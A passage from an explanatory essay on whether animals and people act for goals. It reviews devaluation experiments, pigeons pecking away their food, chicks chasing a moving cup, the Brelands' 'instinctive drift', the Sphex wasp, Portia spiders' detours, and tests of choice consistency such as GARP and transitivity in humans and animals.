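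Insensitivity to value doesn't prove habit, though. Watson and colleagues point out that an animal that is confused, or hasn't learned which action produces which food, will also press equally for both. Researchers in these experiments infer habit when they find no difference, but a small experiment can easily miss a real one. *Hierarchical Action Control* makes the same point. The evidence from the striatum is better because intervening on a specific region restored the difference.

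An animal can be both goal-directed and habitual. Watson and colleagues describe mice that pressed the same lever for the same food in two settings, one with a ratio schedule and the other with an interval schedule. The same mouse could be goal-directed in one setting and habitual in the other.

### Tasting before wanting

A goal-directed rat may not pursue what it needs until it has learned the value of that outcome. Experimenters trained hungry rats to work for sugar solution and food pellets, then made them thirsty instead. The rats worked more for the sugar solution only if they had previously had a chance to drink it while thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson use this example to show how an experimenter could wrongly conclude that a rat has no goal. The rat does act to get the solution, but it has not yet discovered how good the solution is when it is thirsty. Dickinson and Bernard Balleine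 call this discovery incentive learning.

Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe earlier experiments in which rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session and then received an injection that made them ill. When the rats next had access to the lever, they pressed it as much as before, unless they had tasted the sugar again in the meantime and found it disgusting.

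Dickinson had a comparable experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. In the morning he set off, thirsty, to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he got close enough to see the fruit on the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth.

In the 1990s, however, Robert Rescorla found that rats pressed less for a food after it had been paired with illness just once, even though they had no chance to taste it again. Balleine and colleagues think the results differed because of how close the action was to the food. In their earlier experiments, the rats had to press a lever and then push open a flap to reach the food, whereas Rescorla's apparatus had no flap. Flap pushing had changed as soon as the food lost its value, but lever pressing had not.

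To test this explanation, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the others did the reverse. After one session with sugar solution as the reward, eight rats immediately had an injection that made them ill. The other eight had it six hours later, too late for them to associate the illness with the sugar. In an unrewarded test the next day, the rats that had been ill immediately after the session performed the final action less than the others, but the first action just as often. In a second experiment, all the rats were made ill immediately after training, and half then tasted the sugar again. Those rats performed the first action less than the rats that hadn't tasted it again, but the final action just as often.

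Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge's Dead Sea salt experiment seems to contradict the idea that rats have to learn the value of an outcome in a new bodily state. A small metal stick came out of the wall with a sound, and eight seconds later a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats soon learned to keep away from the stick. The experimenters then injected them with chemicals that made their bodies crave salt, a state these rats had never been in. When the stick next appeared, this time without the salt water, the rats ran up to it and gnawed it.

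*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains that researchers use salt because almost no laboratory animal has experienced sodium deficiency before. If the rats had learned only that the stick was bad, they would still have avoided it. They must have associated it with salt in particular, and their reaction to the prospect of salt must have changed with their need for it. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that Frederick Toates had proposed in the 1980s that how strongly a cue attracts an animal depends on the animal's current bodily state.

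The two sets of results are compatible if the brain has more than one way of attaching value to an outcome. The stick came just before the salt, and the rat needed no plan to get the salt. An inborn reaction to something about to enter the mouth can change as soon as the body's needs change. Pressing a lever several steps away from the food depends more on what the rat has learned, by eating, about how good that food is. The experiments with two actions in a row support this explanation, since value affected the action nearest the reward first.

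Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* calls it the only known food that can act as either a punishment or a reward depending on the state of the body. Lack of sodium can kill, so an animal that had to learn the value of salt by trial and error might die before it did. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* reports that when animals lack salt for the first time, their learned actions associated with it can change, not only their reactions to cues. If so, nearness to the reward isn't the whole explanation.

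The salt experiment doesn't meet the belief criterion, because gnawing the stick had never produced salt. It shows that the rats expected salt and that salt had become attractive to them, but not that they gnawed in order to get it.

### Habits in people

People pass devaluation tests easily, and researchers have had difficulty making them fail. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues reported that volunteers who had trained for three days to press keys for snacks kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while those who had trained for one day did not. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) tried five times to produce a habit through longer training, and their last two attempts repeated Tricomi's experiment as closely as possible.

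| Participants | What they worked for | How one outcome lost its value | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Avoiding a shock to either wrist | The experimenter disconnected one wrist | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| 72 | Avoiding a loud noise in either ear | The experimenter removed one earpiece | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| 43 | Coins in a computer game | Some coins now lost points | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
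| 64 | Chocolates and corn chips | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more | 1 day | 3 days |
| 51 | Chocolates and popcorn | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more | 1 day | 3 days |

In the shock experiment, participants cut their responses to the signal for the disconnected wrist by 74 per cent on average, and their responses to the other signal by 2 per cent. Those with more training did no worse. The noise experiment produced very weak evidence of an effect, but the people who had trained longest were no less sensitive than those who had trained least. In the first of the snack experiments, people in the three-day group had each pressed the keys about 8,600 times, and those in the one-day group about 1,900 times. Both groups still pressed less for the snack they had gorged on, and by similar amounts. De Wit and colleagues calculated that the results were about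 four times as probable if longer training made no difference to this reduction as if it did.

The five failures are good evidence that a few days of key-pressing don't make healthy adults ignore the value of the outcome. They are weaker evidence about habits at home, which take weeks or months to form. People in a laboratory also know that somebody is watching them, and if an experimenter unplugs an electrode in front of them, they are likely to think about it. People with compulsive disorders often do badly on these tests. De Wit and colleagues conclude that if the tests barely detect habits in healthy people, poor performance may reflect weak goal-directed control rather than unusually strong habits.

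Averages can also hide differences between people. Watson and colleagues discuss an experiment by Pool and others in which about a third of the participants clearly favoured the snack they still wanted, while the rest responded about equally for that snack and one they no longer wanted. The group still counted as goal-directed. People who reported more worry and discontent became insensitive to the snacks' value sooner.

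Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, moved the experiment out of the laboratory. Participants had a phone game in which they could land a spaceship on a planet at any time of day or night and dig for gold worth real money. Each landing took about ten seconds and cost a little gold. On the third day for one group and the tenth for two others, participants received a message that the warehouse was full. Any gold they found for the rest of that day would be worthless, so further landings would only lose them money.

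Landings fell to about 12 per cent of the previous day's level in the group with short training, and to 23 and 28 per cent in the groups with long training, according to estimates from the study's statistical model. Long training therefore made people less sensitive to value, although most of their behaviour still changed as soon as the gold became worthless.

The result isn't secure, because Gera and colleagues replaced their planned analysis after it fitted the data badly. A separate index of how far each person adapted showed no difference between short and long training. Participants also had to open the game at least five times a day to stay in the study, and the researchers suspect that some paid for extra landings to avoid being dropped. If so, those landings were goal-directed actions that looked like habits.

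People sometimes slip into habits unintentionally, such as driving to work on a Saturday, but these slips have been hard to produce in experiments. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responding after a single session of about an hour, but the researchers excluded about half the participants in one version and 30 per cent in another, and have not yet compared the task with people's habits in daily life. Gardner (2024) concludes in *What is habit and how can it be used* that the persistence seen in laboratory animals does not reliably appear in people in real-world settings.

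### Which goals the tests detect

Rats and mice have passed tests of both value and causation. Marmosets have passed the test of causation, and other monkeys and humans have passed devaluation tests. For these animals, at least some actions depend on a represented goal, and the goal is usually quite specific, such as strawberry juice in the next few seconds. We can conclude much less about animals that have failed the tests or never taken them. A rat, for example, can fail just because it has not yet tasted sugar when thirsty.

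None of this shows whether the rat wants its pellet for the sake of something else. A hedonist can say that illness made the pellet unpleasant, and a supporter of bodily balance can say that it made the rat's brain expect harm from eating it. A pluralist can say that the rat wanted sugar and now doesn't. All three predict that the rat will press less. Incentive learning is a slight problem for anyone who thinks a single controller compares every action with the body's present needs, because the thirsty rat ignores a lever that would help it. But Keramati and Gutkin's theory allows the brain to misjudge what a food will do, so they could say the rat has to learn this too.

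To test for a top-level goal, such as pleasure, in the same way, an experimenter would have to make that goal undesirable and see whether the animal stopped wanting everything else. Injecting a rat with lithium chloride can make it averse to sugar, but nobody has found an injection that does this for pleasure.

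## Behaviour that carries on when it defeats its purpose

The marmosets touched their screen less when touching it made little difference to how much juice they got. Other experimenters have arranged for an animal's action to prevent the outcome it seems meant to produce. An animal that acts because it knows what its action leads to should stop, whereas one that follows a fixed rule may carry on.

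### Pigeons that peck away their food

When a small disc on the wall lights up a few seconds before grain arrives, hungry pigeons start to peck the disc, although they would get the grain anyway. Brown and Jenkins discovered this in 1968. According to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, 68 of their 70 pigeons pecked the disc within 160 trials, and most began between the 20th and 40th trials.

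A year later, Williams and Williams tested pigeons with a procedure, now known as negative automaintenance, in which pecking prevented the delivery of food. The disc lit up for six seconds and grain followed, unless the pigeon pecked the disc, which turned off the light and cancelled the grain. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) reports that most of the birds went on pecking, though less than before. Only one pigeon in the first experiment collected more than 90 per cent of the available food.

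Schwartz (1972), in *The role of positive conditioned reinforcement in the maintenance of keypecking*, tested whether the pigeons pecked because they had come to like turning off the light, which normally went out just as the grain arrived. He kept the disc lit until the grain was gone, so that darkness now marked the end of a meal. For two of his four pigeons, a peck also left the light on and only cancelled the grain. Those two pecked on 65 and 66 per cent of trials, and the other two on 47 and 50 per cent, so the pigeons weren't pecking to turn off the light. Ten of Williams and Williams's 13 birds pecked less often than any of Schwartz's, which gives an idea of the size of the original effect.

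*Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance* (1973) describes an experiment in which one colour of light came before food and another before an electric shock, and a peck would cancel either. The pigeons pecked on the food trials, and so lost the food, but didn't peck on the shock trials, when a peck would have prevented the shock. Their pecking seems to have depended more on what the light predicted than on the effect of pecking.

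But the pigeons did take some account of what pecking achieved. Williams and Williams added a second disc that lit up at the same time as the first. The pigeons could peck this one without losing anything, and they came to prefer it. When the experimenters swapped the roles of the two discs without warning, the pigeons soon switched their preference.

*Negative automaintenance omission training is effective* (Sanabria and colleagues, 2006) reports much less persistence. Twelve pigeons had 17 to 27 sessions in which pecks cancelled the food, and their pecking fell to an average of 1.3 pecks a minute, close to the rate for untrained birds. Some of them had previously had up to 237 sessions in which pecking did not cancel the food. The disc stayed lit after a peck, unlike in the original experiment, but that probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since it also stayed lit for Schwartz's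 most persistent birds.

Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the pigeons themselves differed. In their model, one system learns what each action leads to, and another makes objects attractive if they have come before food. A simplified version gives leaving the disc alone a score of 0, and pecking a score of

wV − (1 − w)F

where V is the attraction of the light, F is the value of the food that a peck would lose, and w is the weight of the second system. Suppose that F is 1. Lesaint and colleagues set w at 0.9 for the persistent pigeons, so pecking scores higher whenever V is above about 0.11. For the others they set w at 0.2, so V would have to be above 4, which is impossible if the light can't become more attractive than the food it predicts. Each peck lowers V, because no food follows, and each trial without a peck raises it again. A persistent pigeon will therefore stop for a while, collect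 some food, and start pecking again.

They chose w by hand to reproduce the two results, so the model shows only that a difference of this kind could explain them. Better evidence would come from measuring how strongly individual pigeons are drawn to a harmless light, and then checking whether the most strongly drawn birds are also the ones that keep pecking when it means losing food.

Lesaint and colleagues also cite experiments in which rats behaved much as the persistent pigeons did. Yet in other experiments, rats pressed a lever less after the food it delivered had made them ill. So we can't infer from the pigeons' pecking that pigeons have no goals, or even that they don't want the grain.

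### Chicks that chase their food away

If an engineer connected the rudder of Rosenblueth and colleagues' torpedo backwards, every correction would take the torpedo further from its target. In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) did something similar to hungry chicks by altering their surroundings.

The chicks, which had hardly walked anywhere before, had learned to eat from a cup in a long, narrow alley. A device tracked each chick and moved the cup in the same direction. If the cup starts at a distance g, moves k times as far as the chick, and the chick walks a distance x towards it, the new gap is

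g − x + kx

For 20 chicks, k was 2, so the cup moved twice as far as the chick in the same direction. A chick that started 7.6 cm from the cup and walked 7.6 cm towards it ended up 15.2 cm from it, but if the chick walked 7.6 cm away, the cup caught up with it. For the other 20 chicks, k was ½, so they could reach the cup by walking towards it for twice the usual distance. For half of each group, the walls around the chick moved with the cup.

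Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the food each time. It then had ten trials in the same alley with the cup fixed in place.

| What moved | Distance compared with the chick's | Trials on which chicks reached the cup | Same chicks with the cup fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and surroundings | Twice as far | 22% | 97% |
| Cup and surroundings | Half as far | 94% | 96% |
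| Cup alone | Twice as far | 35% | 100% |
| Cup alone | Half as far | 99% | 100% |

The cup's movement alone didn't make the chicks fail, since the control groups coped with a moving cup. The other chicks weren't slow or uninterested, and some ran after the cup so fast that they fell over.

The chicks in the third row improved at first. They learned to walk to a piece of glittery tape on the wall that marked where the cup would meet them, and then turn round and eat. But they began to turn too early, and as soon as they faced the cup they chased it, which drove it away. Hershberger describes chicks strolling away from the cup, pecking at the wall, and then lunging at the cup as if it were prey.

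Chick No. 3, one of those whose whole surroundings moved, did much better. It stood sideways with its head up, ignored the cup and sidestepped until the tape was directly in front of it, and only then lowered its head to eat. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. When it looked down too soon, it chased the cup away, as the other chicks did.

Hershberger concludes that a chick can choose which object to approach but not the movements that bring it closer. Its legs automatically do whatever normally makes the chosen object look larger. The chick could still have a goal under this explanation. Similarly, someone trimming her fringe in a mirror may keep moving the scissors the wrong way even though she clearly wants a straight fringe. She would probably improve with practice, however, while most of the chicks were still failing after 100 trials.

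Hershberger's chicks may have wanted the food but been unable to give up an inborn expectation about how to get to it. Chicks seem to have some stubborn expectations. *woods new preprint on object permanence*, an online summary of a different set of experiments, describes chicks that still acted as if hidden objects continued to exist after seeing thousands of examples in which they did not. On this interpretation, Hershberger's chicks fail Dickinson's belief criterion, because they don't learn what walking does, but his experiment provides little evidence about whether they meet the desire criterion.

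### Trained animals that play with their wages

Keller and Marian Breland trained animals for shops, fairs and television. By 1961 they had worked with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes several animals that learned a task for food and then got worse at it.

The Brelands wanted a display in which a raccoon put money in a piggy bank. The raccoon learned to pick up a coin and drop it into a metal box, though it was reluctant to let go. When the Brelands required two coins for each reward, the raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them in the box. This brought no food, but the raccoon did it more and more often, and the Brelands had to abandon the display.

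Pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a bank several feet away, usually four or five for each reward. They were quick and eager at first. Over weeks or months, one pig after another began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground and toss them in the air with its snout. Eventually a pig might take ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and no longer earn enough food for the day.

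In another display, chickens earned food by pecking a plastic capsule off a slide. About a fifth of them began dragging capsules into the cage and hammering them on the floor instead. They had pecked calmly at stationary capsules, and usually started dragging and hammering them only once the capsules rolled down the slide towards them.

Breland and Breland call this "instinctive drift". Each animal had begun to treat the token as its species treats food in the wild. Pigs root for food, chickens break open seed pods and kill insects, and raccoons may rub crayfish to remove their shells. Similarly, the pigeons came to peck the light after it had repeatedly come before grain.

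A learned habit is a poor explanation, because the well-practised response was the one that broke down. The animals weren't saving effort either, since rooting and tossing are harder work than carrying. A hedonist could say that the pig enjoyed rooting more than eating, and it may have, but then making it hungrier should have made food more attractive and sped up the deliveries. The Brelands found that hunger made the rooting worse. The hedonist could reply that hunger also makes rooting more enjoyable, but that would need evidence besides the rooting itself.

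The Brelands were running a business, and their report is a set of examples, not a controlled experiment. They give the proportion of animals that misbehaved only for the chickens. Their results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that an animal will settle on whichever behaviour brings the most food. Rooting at something associated with food will often lead a wild pig to a meal, but the Brelands' pigs delayed their food by rooting at the wooden dollars.

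### The goose and the wasp

In 1938, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described how a greylag goose retrieves an egg that has rolled out of her nest. She stretches out her neck, places her bill beyond the egg and pulls the egg towards her, moving her bill from side to side to keep it from slipping away. If someone removes the egg after she has started, she often completes the pull without it. The sideways movements stop, which suggests that only they depend on contact with the egg.

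The empty pull is weak evidence against the goose having a goal. It lasts only a moment, and a tennis player who has begun a stroke will also finish it if the ball suddenly vanishes. The empty pull shows that the goose doesn't steer every part of the movement by its result, but it doesn't show why she began the movement.

The digger wasp seems a more serious case. In the nineteenth century, the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a wasp bring a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young. She left it at the entrance and went inside to inspect the nest before taking it in. While she was inside, Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away. When she came out, she brought it back to the entrance and inspected the nest again. Fabre moved the cricket about forty times, and she never took it straight in. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter helped make the wasp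 a standard example of behaviour that looks intelligent but is completely mechanical.

In *The Sphex story* (2013), the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the anecdote to its origins and found that the popular version overstates what observers saw. Fabre had also tested wasps from another colony, and after two or three repetitions they took the cricket straight into the burrow. Later researchers also got mixed results, and endless repetition was not the usual outcome.

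Some wasps repeat the routine many times, but others change it. A second inspection may also be reasonable, since as far as the wasp can tell, whatever moved her cricket might have entered the burrow too. To show that she follows a rule blindly, an experimenter would need a situation in which inspecting again clearly leaves her worse off.

### *Portia*'s detours

The hunting spider *Portia*, which takes roundabout routes to its prey, is another popular example that is less simple than it seems. Okasha, relying on a 2011 account by Barrett, attributes these routes to a rule of thumb about unbroken horizontal lines rather than to planning. Such a rule could work well in the wild, where an unbroken line is often a branch the spider can walk along.

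The rule doesn't easily explain what happens when the spider has to choose after losing sight of the prey. In *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, Cross and Jackson (2016) tested 15 species of jumping spider, including several kinds of *Portia*. Each spider started at the top of a tower, from which it could see two raised walkways, only one of which led to prey. Water kept it from taking a short cut. To reach either walkway, it had to climb down to a platform where it could no longer see or smell the prey (*Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention*).

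All 15 species chose the correct walkway significantly more often than the wrong one, even though some spiders had to pass the wrong one first. Since nothing visible from the platform showed where the prey was, they must have remembered something from the tower.

*Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary* (Cross and Jackson, 2019) describes a later experiment in which spiders always had a detour available and sometimes also a direct causeway. Spiders that had seen prey usually took the causeway if there was one and the detour if there wasn't. Spiders that had seen only pieces of leaf never took the detour, so they weren't just following any path that looked continuous.

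These results suggest that the spiders do some planning, so Okasha's flat denial now looks too strong. But the two explanations can be combined. A spider might use horizontal lines to pick out a route while still on the tower, and then remember where the route begins. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* quotes an earlier study's claim that *Portia* plans the "initial stage" of its detour in this way. Such planning needn't involve a mental map of the whole journey.

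The detour experiments varied the route and what was at the end of it, but not how much the spider wanted the prey. In a test closer to Adams and Dickinson's, experimenters would let a spider see its prey from the tower, then make that kind of prey repellent to the spider before it climbed down. If the spider still set off along the correct walkway, it would have remembered the way without considering whether the prey was still worth reaching.

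## Do choices fit one consistent ranking?

Devaluation tests can show that an animal wants a particular outcome, but not whether it wants that outcome for the sake of something else. Choices between different outcomes are more informative, because a creature with one top-level goal should choose consistently.

Suppose that a rabbit does everything for the sake of survival. If it runs to the burrow rather than the hedge, the burrow must offer it a better chance of surviving. If it would choose the hedge over the open field, the hedge must be safer than the field. The burrow must then be safer than the field too, so the rabbit should never choose the field over the burrow. The same reasoning applies to pleasure, offspring or any other goal that options can serve to a greater or lesser degree, as long as the creature's beliefs and circumstances stay the same. (It might not apply to Aristotle's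 happiness if that has several parts, because options that promote different parts may have no definite order.)

### Cycles and money pumps

Transitivity, one of the conditions for the reward hypothesis, rules out circular preferences. A woman with circular preferences might prefer a holiday in Rome to one in Paris, Paris to Oslo, and Oslo to Rome. Suppose she will pay £10 to swap any holiday for one she likes better. If she starts with a ticket to Oslo, she will pay £10 to change it for Paris, another £10 to change Paris for Rome, and another £10 to change Rome for Oslo. She then has the ticket she started with and £30 less, and the same trades could be repeated, which economists call a money pump.

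A real person would probably notice by the second round of trades and refuse to continue. But she would still have trouble choosing between the three holidays, because whichever she picked, she would prefer one of the others.

### A test for shoppers

Economists can also test consistency by looking at what people buy at different prices. If someone buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, they reveal a preference for the one they bought. Under the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), someone who has revealed a preference for basket x over basket y, directly or through a chain of other choices, must not buy y when x costs less.

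The table shows a shopper who breaks this rule. He has £8 to spend each day. The quantities come from an example in *GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001).

| Day | Price of a juice | Price of a bag of crisps | What he buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £2 | £1 | 3 juices and 2 bags | £7 |
| Tuesday | £1 | £2 | 2 juices and 3 bags | £7 |

On each day he could have bought the other day's basket and had £1 left, enough for another bag of crisps on Monday or another juice on Tuesday. If he always likes to have more, each choice means that he prefers that day's basket to the other, so no fixed ranking fits both choices. In 1967 the economist Sidney Afriat proved that if a person's choices satisfy GARP, some utility function fits them all.

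Afriat also devised an index of how far choices fall short of consistency. We pretend that the shopper could have afforded only baskets that cost up to a fraction e of what he spent, and find the largest e that removes the contradictions. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. This shopper scores 7/8, or 0.875, because with £7 he could only just have afforded the other basket. Roughly speaking, he wasted an eighth of his money.

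### Children, students and Dutch households

Harbaugh and his colleagues gave schoolchildren and students 11 lists, each with three to seven combinations of juice boxes and bags of potato chips. The participants circled their favourite on each list, had two chances to change their minds, and took home their choice from one of the lists.

| Who chose | Average number of the 11 choices that broke GARP | Average index | Share with no violations |
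|---|---|---|---|
| 31 children aged about 7 | 4.3 | 0.93 | 26% |
| 42 children aged about 11 | 2.1 | 0.96 | 62% |
| 55 undergraduates | 2.0 | 0.94 | 65% |
| Simulated random choice | 8.3 | 0.75 | 2% |

The simulation picked each combination as often as the real participants did. Even the youngest children were much more consistent than the simulation, and eleven-year-olds were about as consistent as undergraduates. The eleven-year-olds' scores in a mathematics test were not clearly related to their consistency.

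The researchers had first tried the experiment on graduate students and staff in economics. Most kept choosing as much of one snack as possible because they knew this would satisfy GARP. They later explained that they cared more about avoiding embarrassing violations than about getting the snacks they liked. Their choices were consistent but gave little evidence of what they wanted to eat.

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013), Choi, Kariv and colleagues ran a larger test on 1,182 adults from a panel representative of Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each person divided points between two accounts 25 times, at a different exchange rate each time. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid out one of its two accounts, with equal probability, at €0.25 a point. The average index was 0.881, close to that of the shopper with the juice and crisps. Students and staff at Berkeley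 had averaged 0.954 in an earlier laboratory version with 50 rounds. Among the Dutch participants, older people scored about 5 percentage points lower than younger ones, and people on low incomes scored about 3 percentage points lower than those on high incomes.

Households also had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth when the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher on consistency, after allowing for factors such as income and education. This suggests that some of the inconsistency is poor decision-making rather than a conflict between goals, though it doesn't prove that consistency makes people richer.

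A high consistency score doesn't guarantee good decisions. Someone who always put every point into the same account would score a perfect 1, even though that account was often more expensive and no likelier to pay out. To detect this, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with a mirror image of them, with the two accounts swapped. Someone who cared only about the money should have been just as consistent in the combined set, but the average score fell to 0.733.

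### Tversky's gambles

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky looked for people whose preferences formed a cycle. He used five gambles in which a bigger prize came with a smaller chance of winning. In 2007 dollars, they ran from a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. He expected people to ignore the odds and take the bigger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the series, but to choose the better odds when the gambles came from opposite ends. He screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most likely to do this. Each then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Tversky counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time, and by this standard he found cycles.

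*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) explains why counting majorities can mislead. In its example, a professor teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Whenever a student suggests two meeting places, she picks the one nearer to where she has just taught.

| Day | Nearest | Next | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
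| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

Over a term, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, in each case two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a circle, even though her ranking is consistent every day and her goal is always to walk as little as possible.

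A better test works with the exact frequencies. If someone prefers x to y on 90 per cent of occasions and y to z on 90 per cent, she must hold both preferences at once on at least 80 per cent, and on all of those she must prefer x to z. In general, if P(xy) is the probability of choosing x over y,

P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1

The professor passes, since ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1. Someone who chose x over z only 70 per cent of the time in the other example would fail, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, even though her majority choices fit a single ranking.

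When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data, six of his eight participants broke the inequality somewhere, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, adding a second set of cash gambles and a set with prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. Each student made 818 choices. One student clearly failed on both sets of cash gambles, and nobody clearly failed on the other prizes. Two failures in 54 tests is about as many as chance alone would produce. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's experiment and still found that many individuals' majority choices formed predictable cycles. Both findings could be right, because the professor's majority choices also form a cycle.

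Regenwetter and colleagues make a good case that people rarely have circular preferences at any one moment. But their test allows a person to have a different ranking every time she chooses. The professor's rankings differed because she was in different buildings. The students were choosing between the same gambles in the same room, and a single goal doesn't obviously explain why their rankings should have changed from one minute to the next. Perhaps they were nearly indifferent, or made slips. The test can't distinguish a steady goal with some carelessness from several goals that take turns, as in the hyperbolic discounter's case. (*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* adapts the same test for language models.)

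### Monkeys, bees and jays

Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017), in *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility*, gave two rhesus monkeys choices between bundles of two drinks. They varied the amount of one drink until the monkey chose each bundle half the time, which they took to mean that it liked both equally. One monkey would give up about 0.2 ml of blackcurrant juice for 0.1 ml of grape juice, and the other would give up the same amount for 0.4 ml of water. They repeated this for hundreds of bundles and drew curves joining the bundles that each monkey liked equally.

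The curves didn't cross, and they predicted new choices to within a few hundredths of a millilitre. In the tests of transitivity, the monkeys went against their ranking on 0 to 13 per cent of trials, depending on the bundles. Their scores on a version of Afriat's index ranged from 0.83 to 1. When the experimenters added a third bundle to a pair, the monkeys usually still chose the bundle they had preferred before.

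The monkeys had months of practice, and both drinks in a bundle arrived within half a second of each other. Their rates of exchange also depended on their bodily state. After drinking 100 ml or more of grape juice, they gave up less blackcurrant juice to get extra grape. Monkeys are less consistent when the options are gambles. *Risky choice* found that three monkeys seldom reversed a preference completely, but the strength of their preferences often shifted in ways that broke the independence condition. This was apparently because they gave some probabilities too much weight and others too little.

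Bees and birds provide the best-known evidence of inconsistency. In Shafir's *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994), some bees made intransitive choices, though twelve others were consistent. Waite reported in 2001 that grey jays also made intransitive choices when collecting food to store. The jays had to go farther into a tube to get more food, so each choice involved a trade-off between food and effort.

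Regenwetter and his colleagues criticise both experiments for looking at only one possible cycle and for testing each pair of options separately, which makes false alarms more likely. When they reanalysed the jays' choices with their own test, 4 of the 12 birds still clearly failed. If each bird had a 5 per cent chance of failing by accident, four or more failures would happen only about once in 450 such experiments. This is good evidence that the jays' choices were really inconsistent. The inconsistency need not have been a cycle, though, because the test also assumes that the birds were never indifferent between options.

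Other animals have chosen more consistently. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, found that male fruit flies ranked females from different inbred lines in a transitive order, and that following this order gave them more offspring. Bateson (2002) trained starlings to choose between a feeder that always gave the same number of pellets and two that varied. Their choices were transitive, but the birds favoured their first choice over their second more strongly when all three feeders were available. This is a milder inconsistency than a cycle, but it is still hard to explain if the bird gives each feeder a fixed value.

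Inconsistent choices can also arise in an animal's senses, before its goals affect the choice. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces a worm's inconsistent choices between smells to single sensory neurons. If one smell changes how well the worm detects another, its choices may be inconsistent even if it has only one goal.

### When inconsistent choices pay

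McNamara, Trimmer and Houston show in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* that an animal can violate transitivity, for example by choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, and still get food at the highest possible rate. They explain that this can happen because an option available now may soon disappear, and a better one that is missing may come back.

This example is simpler than their model. A bird finds two foods at a time and wants to eat as much as it can. While it eats one, the other may disappear.

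| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Minutes before it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grub | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Seeds | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Fruit | 10 | 6 | 3 |

If the bird finds the grub and the seeds, it should start with the grub, because the seeds will still be there in four minutes. If it finds the seeds and the fruit, it should start with the seeds, because the fruit will last until it has finished them. If it finds the fruit and the grub, it can have only one, so it should take the fruit. An observer who records only what the bird eats first will conclude that it prefers grubs to seeds, seeds to fruit, and fruit to grubs.

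McNamara and colleagues' argument would be a complete answer if rejected options stayed available in the experiments, but experimenters normally take them away. A bird that understood this and represented food as its goal should stop choosing in a circle, while a bird following an inherited rule that works well in the wild might carry on. So the argument does more to reconcile inconsistent choices with the claim that selection favoured efficient feeding than with the claim that the bird is now trying to get as much food as possible.

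Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, tested an explanation of this kind. Their starlings came to prefer an option that was less likely to produce food but immediately signalled whether food was coming. The information was useless in the laboratory, because the birds couldn't change the result. In the wild, a predator that knows its prey will escape can give up the chase and look for something else. As this explanation predicts, the preference was strong when the information came just after the choice and disappeared when it came just before the outcome, too late to save any time. This successful prediction makes the explanation more convincing than one devised afterwards to fit the choices.

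An animal's condition can also change between choices, as *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* stresses. A jay may be less willing to go far into a tube when it has just eaten well than when it is hungry, so its preferences will look inconsistent if the experimenter compares the two occasions. But there must be a limit on explaining inconsistencies by changes in condition, because otherwise a consistent ranking could be made to fit any behaviour.

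### Looking for the scale in the brain

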